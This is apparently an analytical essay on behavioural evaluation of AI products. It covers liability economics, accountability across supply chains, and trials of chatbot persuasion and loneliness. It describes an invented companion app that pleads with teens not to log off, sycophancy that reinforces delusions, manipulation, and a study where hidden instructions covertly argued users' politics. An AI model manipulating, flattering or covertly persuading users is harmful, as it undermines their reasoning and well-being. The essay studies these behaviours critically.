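# Accountability, expertise and transparency in the behavioural evaluation of AI products

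## What behavioural evaluation is and who takes part in it

Behavioural evaluation tests how an AI product acts towards people and how its conduct affects them. Most of these products are chatbots, tutors, companions and assistants that run on a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. People study with them, ask them about money and health, and tell them their troubles. A behavioural effect is a change in what a person believes, feels, decides or does as a result of using such a product.

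The survey *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behavioural properties of AI systems and their societal impact, in order to inform decisions about their use. These decisions include whether to release a product, change it, recommend it to children or withdraw it, and a test is useful to the extent that it helps someone make them. The word "behavioural" is harder to define. The research agenda *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) has one strand that applies the tools of economics and psychology to the conduct of the AI itself, and another that studies how people and AI interact. Behavioural evaluation covers both, but they need different tests.

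### Capability, conduct and effect

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as solve an equation or write a persuasive essay. A test of conduct records what a product does when a person in a particular situation talks to it, for example whether it encourages self-harm when the user is a distressed teenager. A test of effect measures how the product changes its users, for example whether they are lonelier after a month than similar people who never used it.

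A product can do well on one of these and badly on another. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, call capability a poor proxy for human impact, because models with comparable capability scores can treat users quite differently. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, had earlier divided evaluation slightly differently, into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Their capability layer includes a system's outputs, so it also covers checks for harmful replies. In their example of misinformation, an evaluator can ask whether the system produces falsehoods, whether the people who read them are misled, and whether public trust in shared media suffers.

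Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* why an AI system's effects on people have to be measured in those people and cannot be inferred from the system's behaviour alone. A reviewer can find manipulative language in a reply without learning whether it swayed anyone, and can rate a reply as warm without learning whether the user came to depend on it. They treat this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures.

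Testing a product's conduct is still worthwhile in its own right. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's propensity to manipulate (how often it uses manipulative cues) from its efficacy (how far people's beliefs or actions change after a conversation, against a baseline). Manipulation does harm as a process by undermining a person's reasoning, even if it fails to change her beliefs or actions, but it does harm as an outcome only if they change against her interests. Testers can also observe conduct before release, whereas experiments on effects have to use mild substitutes for serious harm, which testers cannot ethically inflict on volunteers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that if experiments on people establish that a pattern of conduct leads to a certain effect, testers can afterwards look for the pattern alone.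 Until those experiments are done, a good score for conduct does not show how the product affects people.

*Affective AI Safety* (2026), a taxonomy of emotional harms, distinguishes harms that a single reply can cause from harms that can build up over a conversation or a prolonged period, even if no single output is wrong. For example, it is not alarming if a companion tells a user once that it missed her, but it is if the companion says so every evening, whenever she mentions going out. Ibrahim and colleagues call such a pattern compositional, and call harmful behaviour emergent if it appears only after several turns. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for users' well-being, states that single-session tests are poor at detecting regret, hardened beliefs and gradual over-reliance. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call on researchers to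 track changes in people over long periods for much the same reason.

According to *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), an evaluator measures an effect by comparing a person's state after using an AI product with the state a relevant alternative would have produced. The evaluator also chooses an observable way to probe the person's state and decides how long after use to look. For a pupil with an AI tutor, the alternative might be a textbook, the probe an exam without the tutor, and the interval a week or a year. A different choice for any of these may change the result.

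### The effects at issue

The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) sorts AI's influence into affective outcomes (emotions), cognitive outcomes (beliefs and judgements) and behavioural outcomes (words and actions). Most of the effects that worry people involve more than one of these categories.

Persuasion is any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, and much of it is harmless. Akbulut and colleagues call it rational when it works through relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can weigh for herself, and manipulation when it bypasses her reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Counting changed minds does not distinguish the two, so the evaluator also has to examine the conversation.

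Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. This behaviour can have effects such as misplaced confidence and entrenched bias. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about where appropriate affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins, so whoever writes the test has to decide where to draw the line. Agreement can do the most damage when a user is delusional. For example, if a user believes that his neighbours are spying on him and the product agrees, his belief can become stronger.

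Emotional reliance means using an AI product for emotional support to a degree that displaces other relationships or harms the user. Long hours of use alone do not count as emotional reliance. Loss of skill comes from cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. Offloading frees attention for other things but can also weaken memory and problem-solving.

The benefits often come from the same features as the harms. A companion that is always available can comfort someone at an hour when no friend would answer, and a chatbot may be the only support available to someone who cannot afford a therapist or is ashamed to see one. A tutor that makes a pupil attempt the first step can strengthen a skill that ready answers would erode. The Behavioural Insights Team notes that AI companions can ease loneliness but can also encourage people to withdraw from others. If a test counted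 only harms, a product that refused to talk to unhappy people would get the highest score.

### The chain of parties

In an invented case, a small firm sells Wren, a companion app for teenagers. Wren has a personality and a memory of past conversations, but the firm did not train the model behind it. The app sends each message to a large AI developer through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. It also sends a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. A secondary school recommends Wren to pupils who feel isolated. A fifteen-year-old girl downloads it from an app store and talks to it most nights, and after two months she has stopped seeing her friends.

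Here, the AI developer is the model developer, the small firm is the product company, and the school is the deploying organisation. The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes between model providers, system providers and deployers.

| Party | What it can change | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and general conduct; the terms on which others may use it | Its own tests; traffic through the API, usually without knowing who the user is or how she fares |
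| Product company | Wren's personality, prompt, memory, notifications, age checks and filters; the choice of model | Conversations, hours of use, and the results of A/B tests (live experiments that randomly give users different versions) |
| School | Whether to recommend Wren, to whom and with what supervision | The girl's daily life at school; of her conversations, only what Wren reports |
| App store | Whether to list Wren, and at what age rating | Downloads, reviews and complaints |
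| User and family | Whether, when and for what she uses it | Her own conversations and her own life; nothing of other users or of the tests |
| Oversight body | Rules, orders and penalties, within its legal powers | What companies publish or must hand over; complaints; any tests of its own |

The product company sees the most of her use, and the developer has the most control over how the model talks, but neither sees her sitting alone at lunch.

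According to Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), parties in an AI supply chain depend on one another but may understand little about those even one or two steps away, a limit known as the accountability horizon. Faults pass downstream to customers, who struggle to work out where they arose. If Wren starts pleading with users not to log off, the cause may lie in the model's training, the firm's prompt, an overnight update by the developer, or only in the combination. Any organisation in the chain can add its own instructions, often without deployers or users knowing, as *Position is Power* (2025) observes of system prompts. Testing the parts one by one may not reveal the cause, because they blend together like the ingredients of a soup, a comparison made in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026).

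Some limits on what the developer can see protect users. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that product companies attach a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled code that represents one user without revealing the user's name. The code lets the developer trace misuse to a single account, and without it the girl's messages would be hard to connect. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* also tells companies not to process the personal data of children under 13 unless they first set up zero data retention, under which the developer does not store the exchange. This protects the child's privacy but also removes a record that an investigator might later want.

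The party responsible for an AI product's behaviour is not always the one that controls it. The same guidance makes product companies "solely responsible" for lawful use by themselves and their users, although OpenAI also offers them ready-made teen-safety policies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that risk management suffers when responsibility and practical control are separated, and argues that a developer can limit some risks, such as prohibited content, more reliably in the model than many downstream companies could with overlapping safeguards. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier interview research in which engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would instead allocate responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, which is one of several approaches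 found in theories of liability.

What the school sees depends on what it asks for. *Generative AI*, the product safety standards for England that the Department for Education updated in January 2026, requires the supplier who deals with the school to provide assurance even for standards that only a party further up the supply chain can meet. Products for learners should log prompts and responses, alert the school's safeguarding lead to worrying patterns, and report each pupil's hours and level of emotional engagement without disclosing what the pupil wrote. Wren would fail the standards, which also expect products not to cultivate personal relationships with users. An app that pupils install on their own phones, on a teacher's advice, may send the school nothing.

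An oversight body has to find out what tests exist before it can judge whether they are any good. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to explain how they measure, test and monitor negative effects on children and teenagers, before and after release.

Weidinger and colleagues give model developers primary responsibility for testing capability, consider product companies best placed to evaluate human interaction, and look to governments and other outsiders to evaluate systemic impact. This division is reasonable because it follows who has the relevant knowledge. But it also means that the company that profits from teenagers' use of Wren would be the one to evaluate whether Wren makes them lonely.

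### Accountability as answerability

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, by Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, analyses it as answerability, a relation in which an agent justifies its conduct to a forum that supervises, questions and judges it. This relation requires three things. The agent must recognise the forum's authority, so that reporting is obligatory. The forum must be able to question the agent from outside, since an agent cannot be accountable only to itself. The arrangement must also limit the agent's power. By this measure, voluntarily publishing test results informs the public but does not by itself make a developer accountable.

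The relation has seven features, which Novelli and colleagues illustrate with a bank that uses AI to assess a loan. The same features apply to Wren, but less well.

| Feature | The bank loan | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Granting a loan | Emotional support for teenagers |
| Range (about what?) | The algorithm that rates creditworthiness | The design, testing and monitoring of Wren's conversations |
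| Agent (who?) | The bank | The product company, perhaps with the model developer |
| Forum (to whom?) | The customer | A regulator, a court, the girl and her parents |
| Standard | No discriminatory data | A limit on fostering emotional reliance, if anyone has set one |
| Process (how?) | A request for an explanation | Inspection of test records and usage data |
| Implications | Possibly a revised decision | A changed product, a fine, damages |

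The bank's customer knows that the bank refused her, when it did so, and roughly what she can complain about. The girl faced no single decision, and she may not think that anything has harmed her. The standard for her case is also unsettled, so the forum would have to decide what counts as too much reliance while judging whether the company allowed it.

Novelli and colleagues also describe two ways accountability can go wrong. In the problem of "many hands", so many parties contribute to an outcome that nobody can determine individual responsibility, so no one answers for it. The problem of "many eyes" arises when there are many forums with different expectations, which leads to an inefficient build-up of procedures. Wren could have both problems at once if a school, an app store and a regulator each demanded a different form from the product company and none of them questioned the developer.

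### Three questions

Behavioural evaluation of AI products raises the questions of who is accountable for a behavioural effect, who is competent to judge the tests meant to detect it, and what the parties disclose about those tests. Success on one does not guarantee success on the others. For example, a regulator may have full legal powers but no psychologist on its staff, or it may have both but never receive the test records.

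Each kind of evidence helps more with some of these questions than with others, because access and independence rarely go together. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, grades assessments by how much control the company keeps over what the assessor may examine, ask and publish. Insiders can test thoroughly, but outsiders are freer to report what they find. A controlled experiment can establish cause, which matters for deciding who is accountable, but judging the experiment takes training in statistics and psychology. Outsiders can run simulated conversations and publish every transcript, but the transcripts record only the product's behaviour. A company's own data cover many real users, but privacy and commercial secrecy keep most of the data from outsiders. A lawsuit can bring a named company before a forum and reveal internal documents, but one case cannot establish the base rate, which is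 how often such harm occurs among all users. Legal texts specify who must answer, but the records of oversight bodies are needed to find out whether anyone did.

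## Theories of who should answer for behavioural harm

Several parties could have helped the girl who stopped seeing her friends after two months with Wren. The firm could have rewritten its prompt, the developer could have trained the model differently, and the school could have recommended a lunchtime club instead. Economists who study accident law choose between such parties by asking who can prevent the harm most cheaply.

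### Least-cost prevention

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, an idea found in legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 work. If that party has to pay for the harm, it will prevent it whenever prevention costs less, and nobody else needs to spend anything. Suppose Wren, a chatbot, pleads with users not to log off because of one line in its prompt. The firm that deploys Wren is the least-cost avoider because it can delete the line in a minute, whereas parents would have to read every conversation. If the pleading comes from the model's training, the least-cost avoider is the developer.

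The economist Shavell points out in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that the notion depends on the strong assumption that either party can prevent the accident alone by taking one fixed step. Often each party can only make the harm less likely, and then it is best for several of them to take some care. Shavell therefore looks for the level of care that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm. More care is worth its cost until an extra dollar spent on it reduces expected harm by less than a dollar.

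Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its care fell below a standard that the court sets. Both rules lead to the best level of care if victims always sue and injurers can always pay. The court has to measure the harm under either rule, but under negligence it also has to work out which tests a careful company would have run, which is hard when experts disagree about how to test for emotional reliance. A negligence rule also gives a company that has taken due care no reason to limit how many people use the product or for how long, because the company owes nothing for the harm that remains.

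### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability after harm with safety rules before it. The choice depends on whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they cause, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Companies usually know their own products best, which favours liability, but they might be unable to pay or might never be sued, which favours rules.

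Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models two weaknesses of liability: victims may not sue, and a company may not have enough assets to pay for the harm it causes. A company that cares only about its own costs minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *x* is its spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of harm given that spending, *q* is the probability that victims sue, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm *h* and the company's assets *y*. If *q* is less than 1, or *y* is less than *h*, the company takes too little care.

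Shavell expects few suits where harm is hard to trace to its source or thinly spread over many people, and behavioural harm is often both. A teenager may be lonely for many reasons, which makes it hard to show that a product is responsible. If an AI tutor slightly weakens the writing of a million pupils, perhaps none of them has a case worth bringing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive eases the victim's burden of proof, but someone still has to notice the harm and suspect the product. A company may also run out of assets to pay damages. Futurism reported in October 2026, in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, that the companion service Character.AI had announced its bankruptcy after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

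Rules are also flawed, because a regulator that cannot see how risky each company is has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. In most cases Shavell therefore recommends using both rules and liability. Liability pushes the riskier companies to exceed the minimum standard, so the regulator can set it lower than it would without liability. If suits are very unlikely or companies' assets are very small, however, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to rely on the rule alone.

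### A firm that will not pay for a test

Suppose a flaw in Wren would do $300 million of harm across all its users. The probability of that harm is 10% if the firm releases the app untested, and 2% if it tests first and repairs what it finds. Testing costs $5 million and reduces expected harm by $24 million, from $30 million to $6 million, so society gains $19 million overall.

The firm has only 30 million to lose, and limited liability protects its owners from losing more than they have put into the company. The firm's expected loss is therefore 3 million without the test (10% of 30 million) and 0.6 million with it. The test would save the firm 2.4 million but cost 5 million, so the firm does not test, even if it knows all these figures.

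The firm would test under strict liability if it had at least 62.5 million to lose. Under a negligence rule that treated testing as due care, 50 million would be enough, because a firm that had tested would owe nothing. A firm with 30 million would not test under either rule.

A rich company may also decide not to test, because it is unlikely to be sued. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish a cap on what an injurer pays, as with the small firm, from a proportional reduction, as with a company that could pay the whole 300 million but faces a suit only one time in ten. The test saves this company 2.4 million too, and would be worth the money only if the company expected a suit more than one time in five. Reducing the harm from 300 million to 100 million would still benefit the rich company, but not the small firm, which loses its 30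 million in either case.

The table shows how other arrangements would change the small firm's choice. All sums are expected costs in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Without the test | With the test | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, 30 million in assets | 3 | 5.6 | No |
| Strict liability, 300 million in assets | 30 | 11 | Yes |
| Compulsory full insurance; insurer can check for the test | 30 | 11 | Yes |
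| Compulsory full insurance; insurer cannot check | 30 | 35 | No |
| Testing duty, with liability up to 30 million | 3, plus the expected penalty | 5.6 | Yes, if the expected penalty exceeds 2.6 |
| Developer liable for what the firm cannot pay | 3 for the firm, 27 for the developer | 5.6 for the firm, 5.4 for the developer | Yes, if the developer can insist on it or pay for it |

The firm would not buy full insurance voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover harm that it would otherwise leave to its victims. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes this problem. If the law makes insurance compulsory, a fair premium is 30 million for an untested app and 6 million for a tested one, so the firm would choose to test. But if the insurer cannot tell whether an app has been properly tested, it charges everyone the untested rate, and the firm has even less reason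 to test than it had without insurance. In this example, that premium would also take everything the firm owns, so it would probably not launch. Shavell expects insurers to have more trouble observing conduct than checking that someone has installed a safety device. An insurer can easily confirm that a test report exists, but judging the quality of the test requires the same expertise that a regulator needs.

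A testing duty works if the firm expects to lose more than 2.6 million by ignoring it. If the regulator catches half of the firms that skip the test, the fine has to exceed 5.2 million. The firm will also look for the cheapest test that satisfies the rule, so a vaguely written duty may improve safety very little. The duty also does not correct the decision to launch. A firm that tests expects to pay 5.6 million, while the cost to society is 11 million (5 million for the test and 6 million in remaining harm). An app with benefits of 8 million would therefore go on sale even though society would be better off without it.

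The last arrangement extends liability to the model developer. According to Shavell, extending liability to a related party reduces risk to the extent that the party has assets at stake and can control the injurer's behaviour. A developer liable for the remaining 270 million would save 21.6 million by having Wren tested. It could make the test a condition of using its API, pay for the test, or run the test itself. If it could not tell which customers had tested, it could only charge all of them more or turn the small ones away.

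### Approval, testing and liability in one model

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add a decision that the example leaves out, which is how novel a product to build. In their economic model, one company makes this decision for an AI algorithm and sells licences to *N* households. A more novel product is more useful, but its side effects are harder to predict. These side effects, such as political polarisation, are externalities, meaning that they affect everyone, including people who never bought the product.

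The side effects harm the company as much as they harm each household, but the company ignores the harm to others. Let *u* stand for the product's usefulness and φ² for the harm to each party, on the same scale. The company is willing to sell if φ² is at most *u*. A planner who cares about everyone counts the harm *N* + 1 times, once for each of the *N* households and once for the company, and so allows the sale only if φ² is at most *u*/(*N* + 1). Products with φ² above *u*/(*N* + 1) but below *u* make money for the company and leave society worse off.

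Guerreiro and colleagues then let the company run a beta test, releasing the product to a small group to measure harm before deciding whether to sell it to everyone. The company and the planner both want a test when the uncertainty is very high, and neither wants one when it is very low. In the middle range, the company releases the product at once, while the planner would test it first.

Testing can also make more ambitious products acceptable. In a numerical example, the company chooses a novelty level of 0.6. A planner who had to release without testing would choose 0.16, but one who could test first would choose 10.7, because they could withdraw the product if the results were bad.

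Suppose a regulator controls release and approves a product only if it benefits society. This keeps the worst products off the market, but approval alone is not enough. The company still decides what to develop and ignores most of the harm that approved products do, so it chooses too much novelty.

Full liability works better. If the company has to pay for all the harm to others, its profit rises and falls with society's welfare, and it makes the right choices about novelty, testing and release without anyone's approval. This holds only if the company can pay. Guerreiro and colleagues model limited liability by capping the payment at the company's revenue. Once the harm is known, the cap does little damage, because a company whose product does more harm than good has nothing to gain by keeping it on sale. Before the harm is known, the cap does much more damage. The worst outcomes cost the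 company no more than moderately bad ones, so, much like the firm behind Wren, it takes too much risk and tests too little.

One proposed solution is to require testing and hold the company liable up to the cap. Whenever testing is worthwhile, this leads the company to make the choices that are best for society. The remaining loss comes from delaying products that were safe enough to release immediately, and this loss is small if the test is short compared with the product's life.

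Most of the effects discussed here harm the users themselves, a case that an appendix covers under the name "internalities". Households buy the product for its usefulness and overlook what it does to them. The company does not use its own product, so without regulation it never tests for such harm and never withdraws the product, however severe the harm. Mandatory testing with limited liability again performs well, but less reliably, because a company whose product causes harm exceeding its revenue is merely indifferent between selling and withdrawing it. Any small advantage of staying on the market, such as a growing user base, could lead the company to sell.

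The case for mandatory testing is strong in this model partly because a trial on a tiny group reveals the harm perfectly. A real trial of a few weeks could miss a dependence that takes a year to develop, or a delusion that affects one user in 100,000, and the delay from a trial long enough to catch them would be expensive. Guerreiro and colleagues concede that measuring the harm is difficult and would require regulators to invest heavily in expertise. Their model also has only one company, so it cannot show how a model developer and a product company should divide the cost.

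### Many hands

That division is difficult because of the problem of many hands, which *What's my role?* (2024) traces to Thompson. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this problem as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems, and in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply all four to machine learning. The other three are treating bugs as unavoidable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership without liability, in which companies keep the rights to their software but disclaim the consequences in their terms of service.

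Liability can fail to prompt worthwhile testing when several companies share responsibility for a harm, even if all of them can pay. Suppose that five solvent companies contributed equally to Wren's flaw, and a court would charge each a fifth of the harm. The test is still worth 24 million to the five together, but only 4.8 million to each, which is less than the 5 million it costs, so each would rather leave it to the others. They could agree to split the cost, but first they would have to discover that they share a problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes knowledge of risks as siloed within each company, probably because of commercial confidentiality.

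Shared liability lets a victim claim the full amount from any company that contributed to the harm, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. The girl's parents would not have to prove whether the training or the prompt caused the harm, and if the small firm went bankrupt, the developer would cover the firm's share. Cooper and colleagues allow for this, writing that accountable parties may include some who were not directly responsible, because they have the money to pay or can explain what happened. This can be unfair to a developer that has to pay for a customer's reckless prompt, since the developer can recover the money only if the customer is able to pay.

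Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues that developers should supply systems that people can oversee, and that the organisations that deploy them should actually oversee them. One of the chapter's examples is Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government introduced in 2016 to find overpaid welfare benefits. It miscalculated debts and left citizens to prove it wrong. In 2019 the Federal Court ruled that the scheme was unlawful and that the government had failed to check the system's results. A school that recommended Wren and never asked how pupils were getting on would have made a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

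Shared responsibility works better for compensation than for testing. If five companies all have a duty to test, each can assume that another has done it. A testing duty should therefore specify which company must arrange the test, even if several would have to pay for the harm.

### Consent, foresight and the small firm

Adults may reasonably object when others decide, without asking them, what counts as harm to them. A widower who knows that his companion is software, and prefers an evening with it to one at a club, may not regard his reliance as harm. Economic theory also supports giving users some responsibility for avoiding harm. If injurers compensate every loss in full, victims have no financial reason to be careful, which is why many legal systems reduce or refuse compensation to people who neglected their own safety. Shavell shows that such rules can lead both injurers and victims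 to take proper care.

Consent, however, covers only what a person knows about. In the model of internalities, buyers agree to the usefulness but overlook the harm, which the company can measure. Consent is weaker still if the user is fifteen, or if months of use have changed what she wants. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) add the political worry that blaming individuals for using AI draws attention away from corporations and governments. A sensible compromise is to let informed adults accept risks that the company has tested for and disclosed, but not to let consent excuse the company for risks it never looked for.

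Model developers can object that they cannot foresee everything their customers will build. The philosopher Andreas Matthias generalised this point in 2004 when he coined the term "responsibility gap". As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, a manufacturer cannot be responsible for a learning system whose behaviour it can neither predict nor control. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, replies that AI systems mediate harm but do not cause it by themselves. On this view, the real difficulty is that many people contribute to the harm, and lawmakers who treat the system as autonomous underestimate how much those people could prevent.

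Kim's reply is persuasive about kinds of use but less so about single conversations. No developer could have predicted what Wren would tell one girl on a particular night. But a developer that sells companion apps access to its model knows that lonely people will use those apps, and it can test how the model treats them. Uncertainty about the result is a reason to run the test. The objection has more force against liability for a use that the developer prohibited and could not detect.

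Testing would cost the firm behind Wren a sixth of its assets, while the same bill would be minor for a large competitor. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts' mistakes make liability unpredictable, which deters companies from entering a market or innovating. They propose safety standards that companies can meet in advance to reduce their liability or sometimes remove it. This would help small firms to plan. But if a completed test removed all liability, the firm would have little financial reason to act on harm that emerged later. Where tests are still crude, it is therefore safer to reduce liability than to remove it.

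Other remedies can exclude small firms. A rule that only companies with 300 million in assets may offer companions would ensure that victims could collect, but it would keep out firms that could easily afford the 6 million of expected harm that remains after testing. Shavell criticises minimum-asset rules on the same ground. A testing duty can also be wasteful. If a recipe assistant could do at most 30 million of harm, with the same probabilities, a 5 million test would save only 2.4 million. The duty should therefore depend on the possible harm rather than the firm's size, since a small firm can have many users. Developers could reduce the burden by running tests that many small customers rely on, as long as someone also checks each finished product.

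### Who decides what counts as harm

All these calculations start with a figure for harm, and somebody has to decide what it includes. That decision depends partly on values, such as whether an hour a night with an AI companion is a comfort or a loss. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, calls individual and organisational accountability essential, but argues that it leaves such questions to "subpolitics", the closed discussions of data scientists, standards bodies and other experts. Such accountability also misses harm that no single decision caused. For example, when Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, social workers did not regain the skills and discretion they had lost to automation.

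He proposes democratic control in a weak and a strong form. The weak form covers governments' use of AI and requires transparency, specific legislation and a supervisor independent of the executive. The strong form also covers private systems. Citizens' assemblies would set the broad purposes for which AI is acceptable, and other bodies that include the people affected would make binding rules for fields such as social care. In Wren's case, such a body could decide whether companions for under-sixteens should exist at all, which a court would never decide in a lawsuit against one firm.

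Critics doubt that ordinary citizens know enough to take part in these assemblies. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers that members would decide which values a system should serve, and would not have to choose accuracy measures or training data. They would question experts who disagree with one another, since a single panel of experts could capture the assembly. Bogiatzis-Gibbons does not specify how members would be chosen or how they would vote, and acknowledges that democratic decisions take substantial resources, so assemblies could not review every update to every app. They could decide what a regulator should treat as harmful reliance in a child, and the regulator and the courts could then apply that standard to particular companies.

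## Controlled experiments on people who use AI products

A regulator that has defined harmful reliance in a child still has to find out whether a particular app causes it. Suppose the heaviest users of Wren, the invented companion app, are also the loneliest. Wren may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to use it more, or a change of school may have led to both. A researcher can adjust for differences she has measured, such as age, but not for those she never thought of.

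Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets which version of a product, the groups (or "arms") will on average be alike in every other way, including in ways nobody measured. Any later difference between them comes from the product or from chance, and researchers can estimate statistically how large a difference chance alone would produce.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The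 assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these. The amount of use was not randomised, and participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

Only the first of these results comes from random assignment, so the second is open to the same three explanations as the loneliness of Wren's users. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots seemed to make them lonelier. Knowing which came first rules out some explanations, but a bereavement could still cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

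The null result from MIT and OpenAI also has limits. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial compared kinds of chatbot and could not show whether any was better than no chatbot. It could also have missed small effects. If each mode had a third of the participants, a simple comparison of two modes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Adjusting for participants' starting scores makes the trial more sensitive, but it would probably still miss an effect a quarter of that size.

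### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

Persuasion is easier to test than loneliness because opinions can change within minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, typically spent about 14 minutes chatting by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

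The AI models moved opinion further than any group of humans did. They outperformed ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6. They also outperformed elite debaters by 4.6 points, though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

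One experiment also tested why the AI was more persuasive than the debaters. The researchers restricted it to about a debater's length and speed, cutting its replies from 294 words to roughly 55 and delaying them by about 92 seconds. Its lead over the debaters, who had by then received coaching, disappeared. Because the researchers assigned this restriction at random, the result shows that length and speed together produce the lead, but not which matters more. They suspect the real cause is the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims closely predicted persuasion across the experiments, but the researchers did not randomise it separately, so this evidence is weaker. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

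When 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These participants had agreed to discuss a policy for money, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore built their own chatbot platform and paid registered American voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks they divided 3,160 users at random into three arms:

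- For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) whenever the subject arose naturally.
- Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

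Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about payments of $1,500 a month.

Part of the gap arises because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the first arm never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Velez and colleagues still included these people in the analysis. This approach, called intention-to-treat analysis, keeps the arms comparable, because people who discuss the economy with a chatbot differ from people who do not. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for the people the instruction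 reached. The subject's rarity therefore explains a factor of two in the gap, leaving a factor of about five. Much of that is probably because hints are weak. The sentences that mentioned basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open arm.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much an AI can influence someone who sits down to argue with it, while Velez and colleagues measured how much one hidden instruction influences people who are using a chatbot for other purposes. A company that wanted more influence could write a less restrained instruction or train the model to persuade. Velez and colleagues reply that users would notice and leave. Their participants did rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, but they sent about as many messages as the control group. The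 message count is weak evidence of whether users would leave, because participants earned $4 for every week in which they held ten conversations.

### A month with a companion

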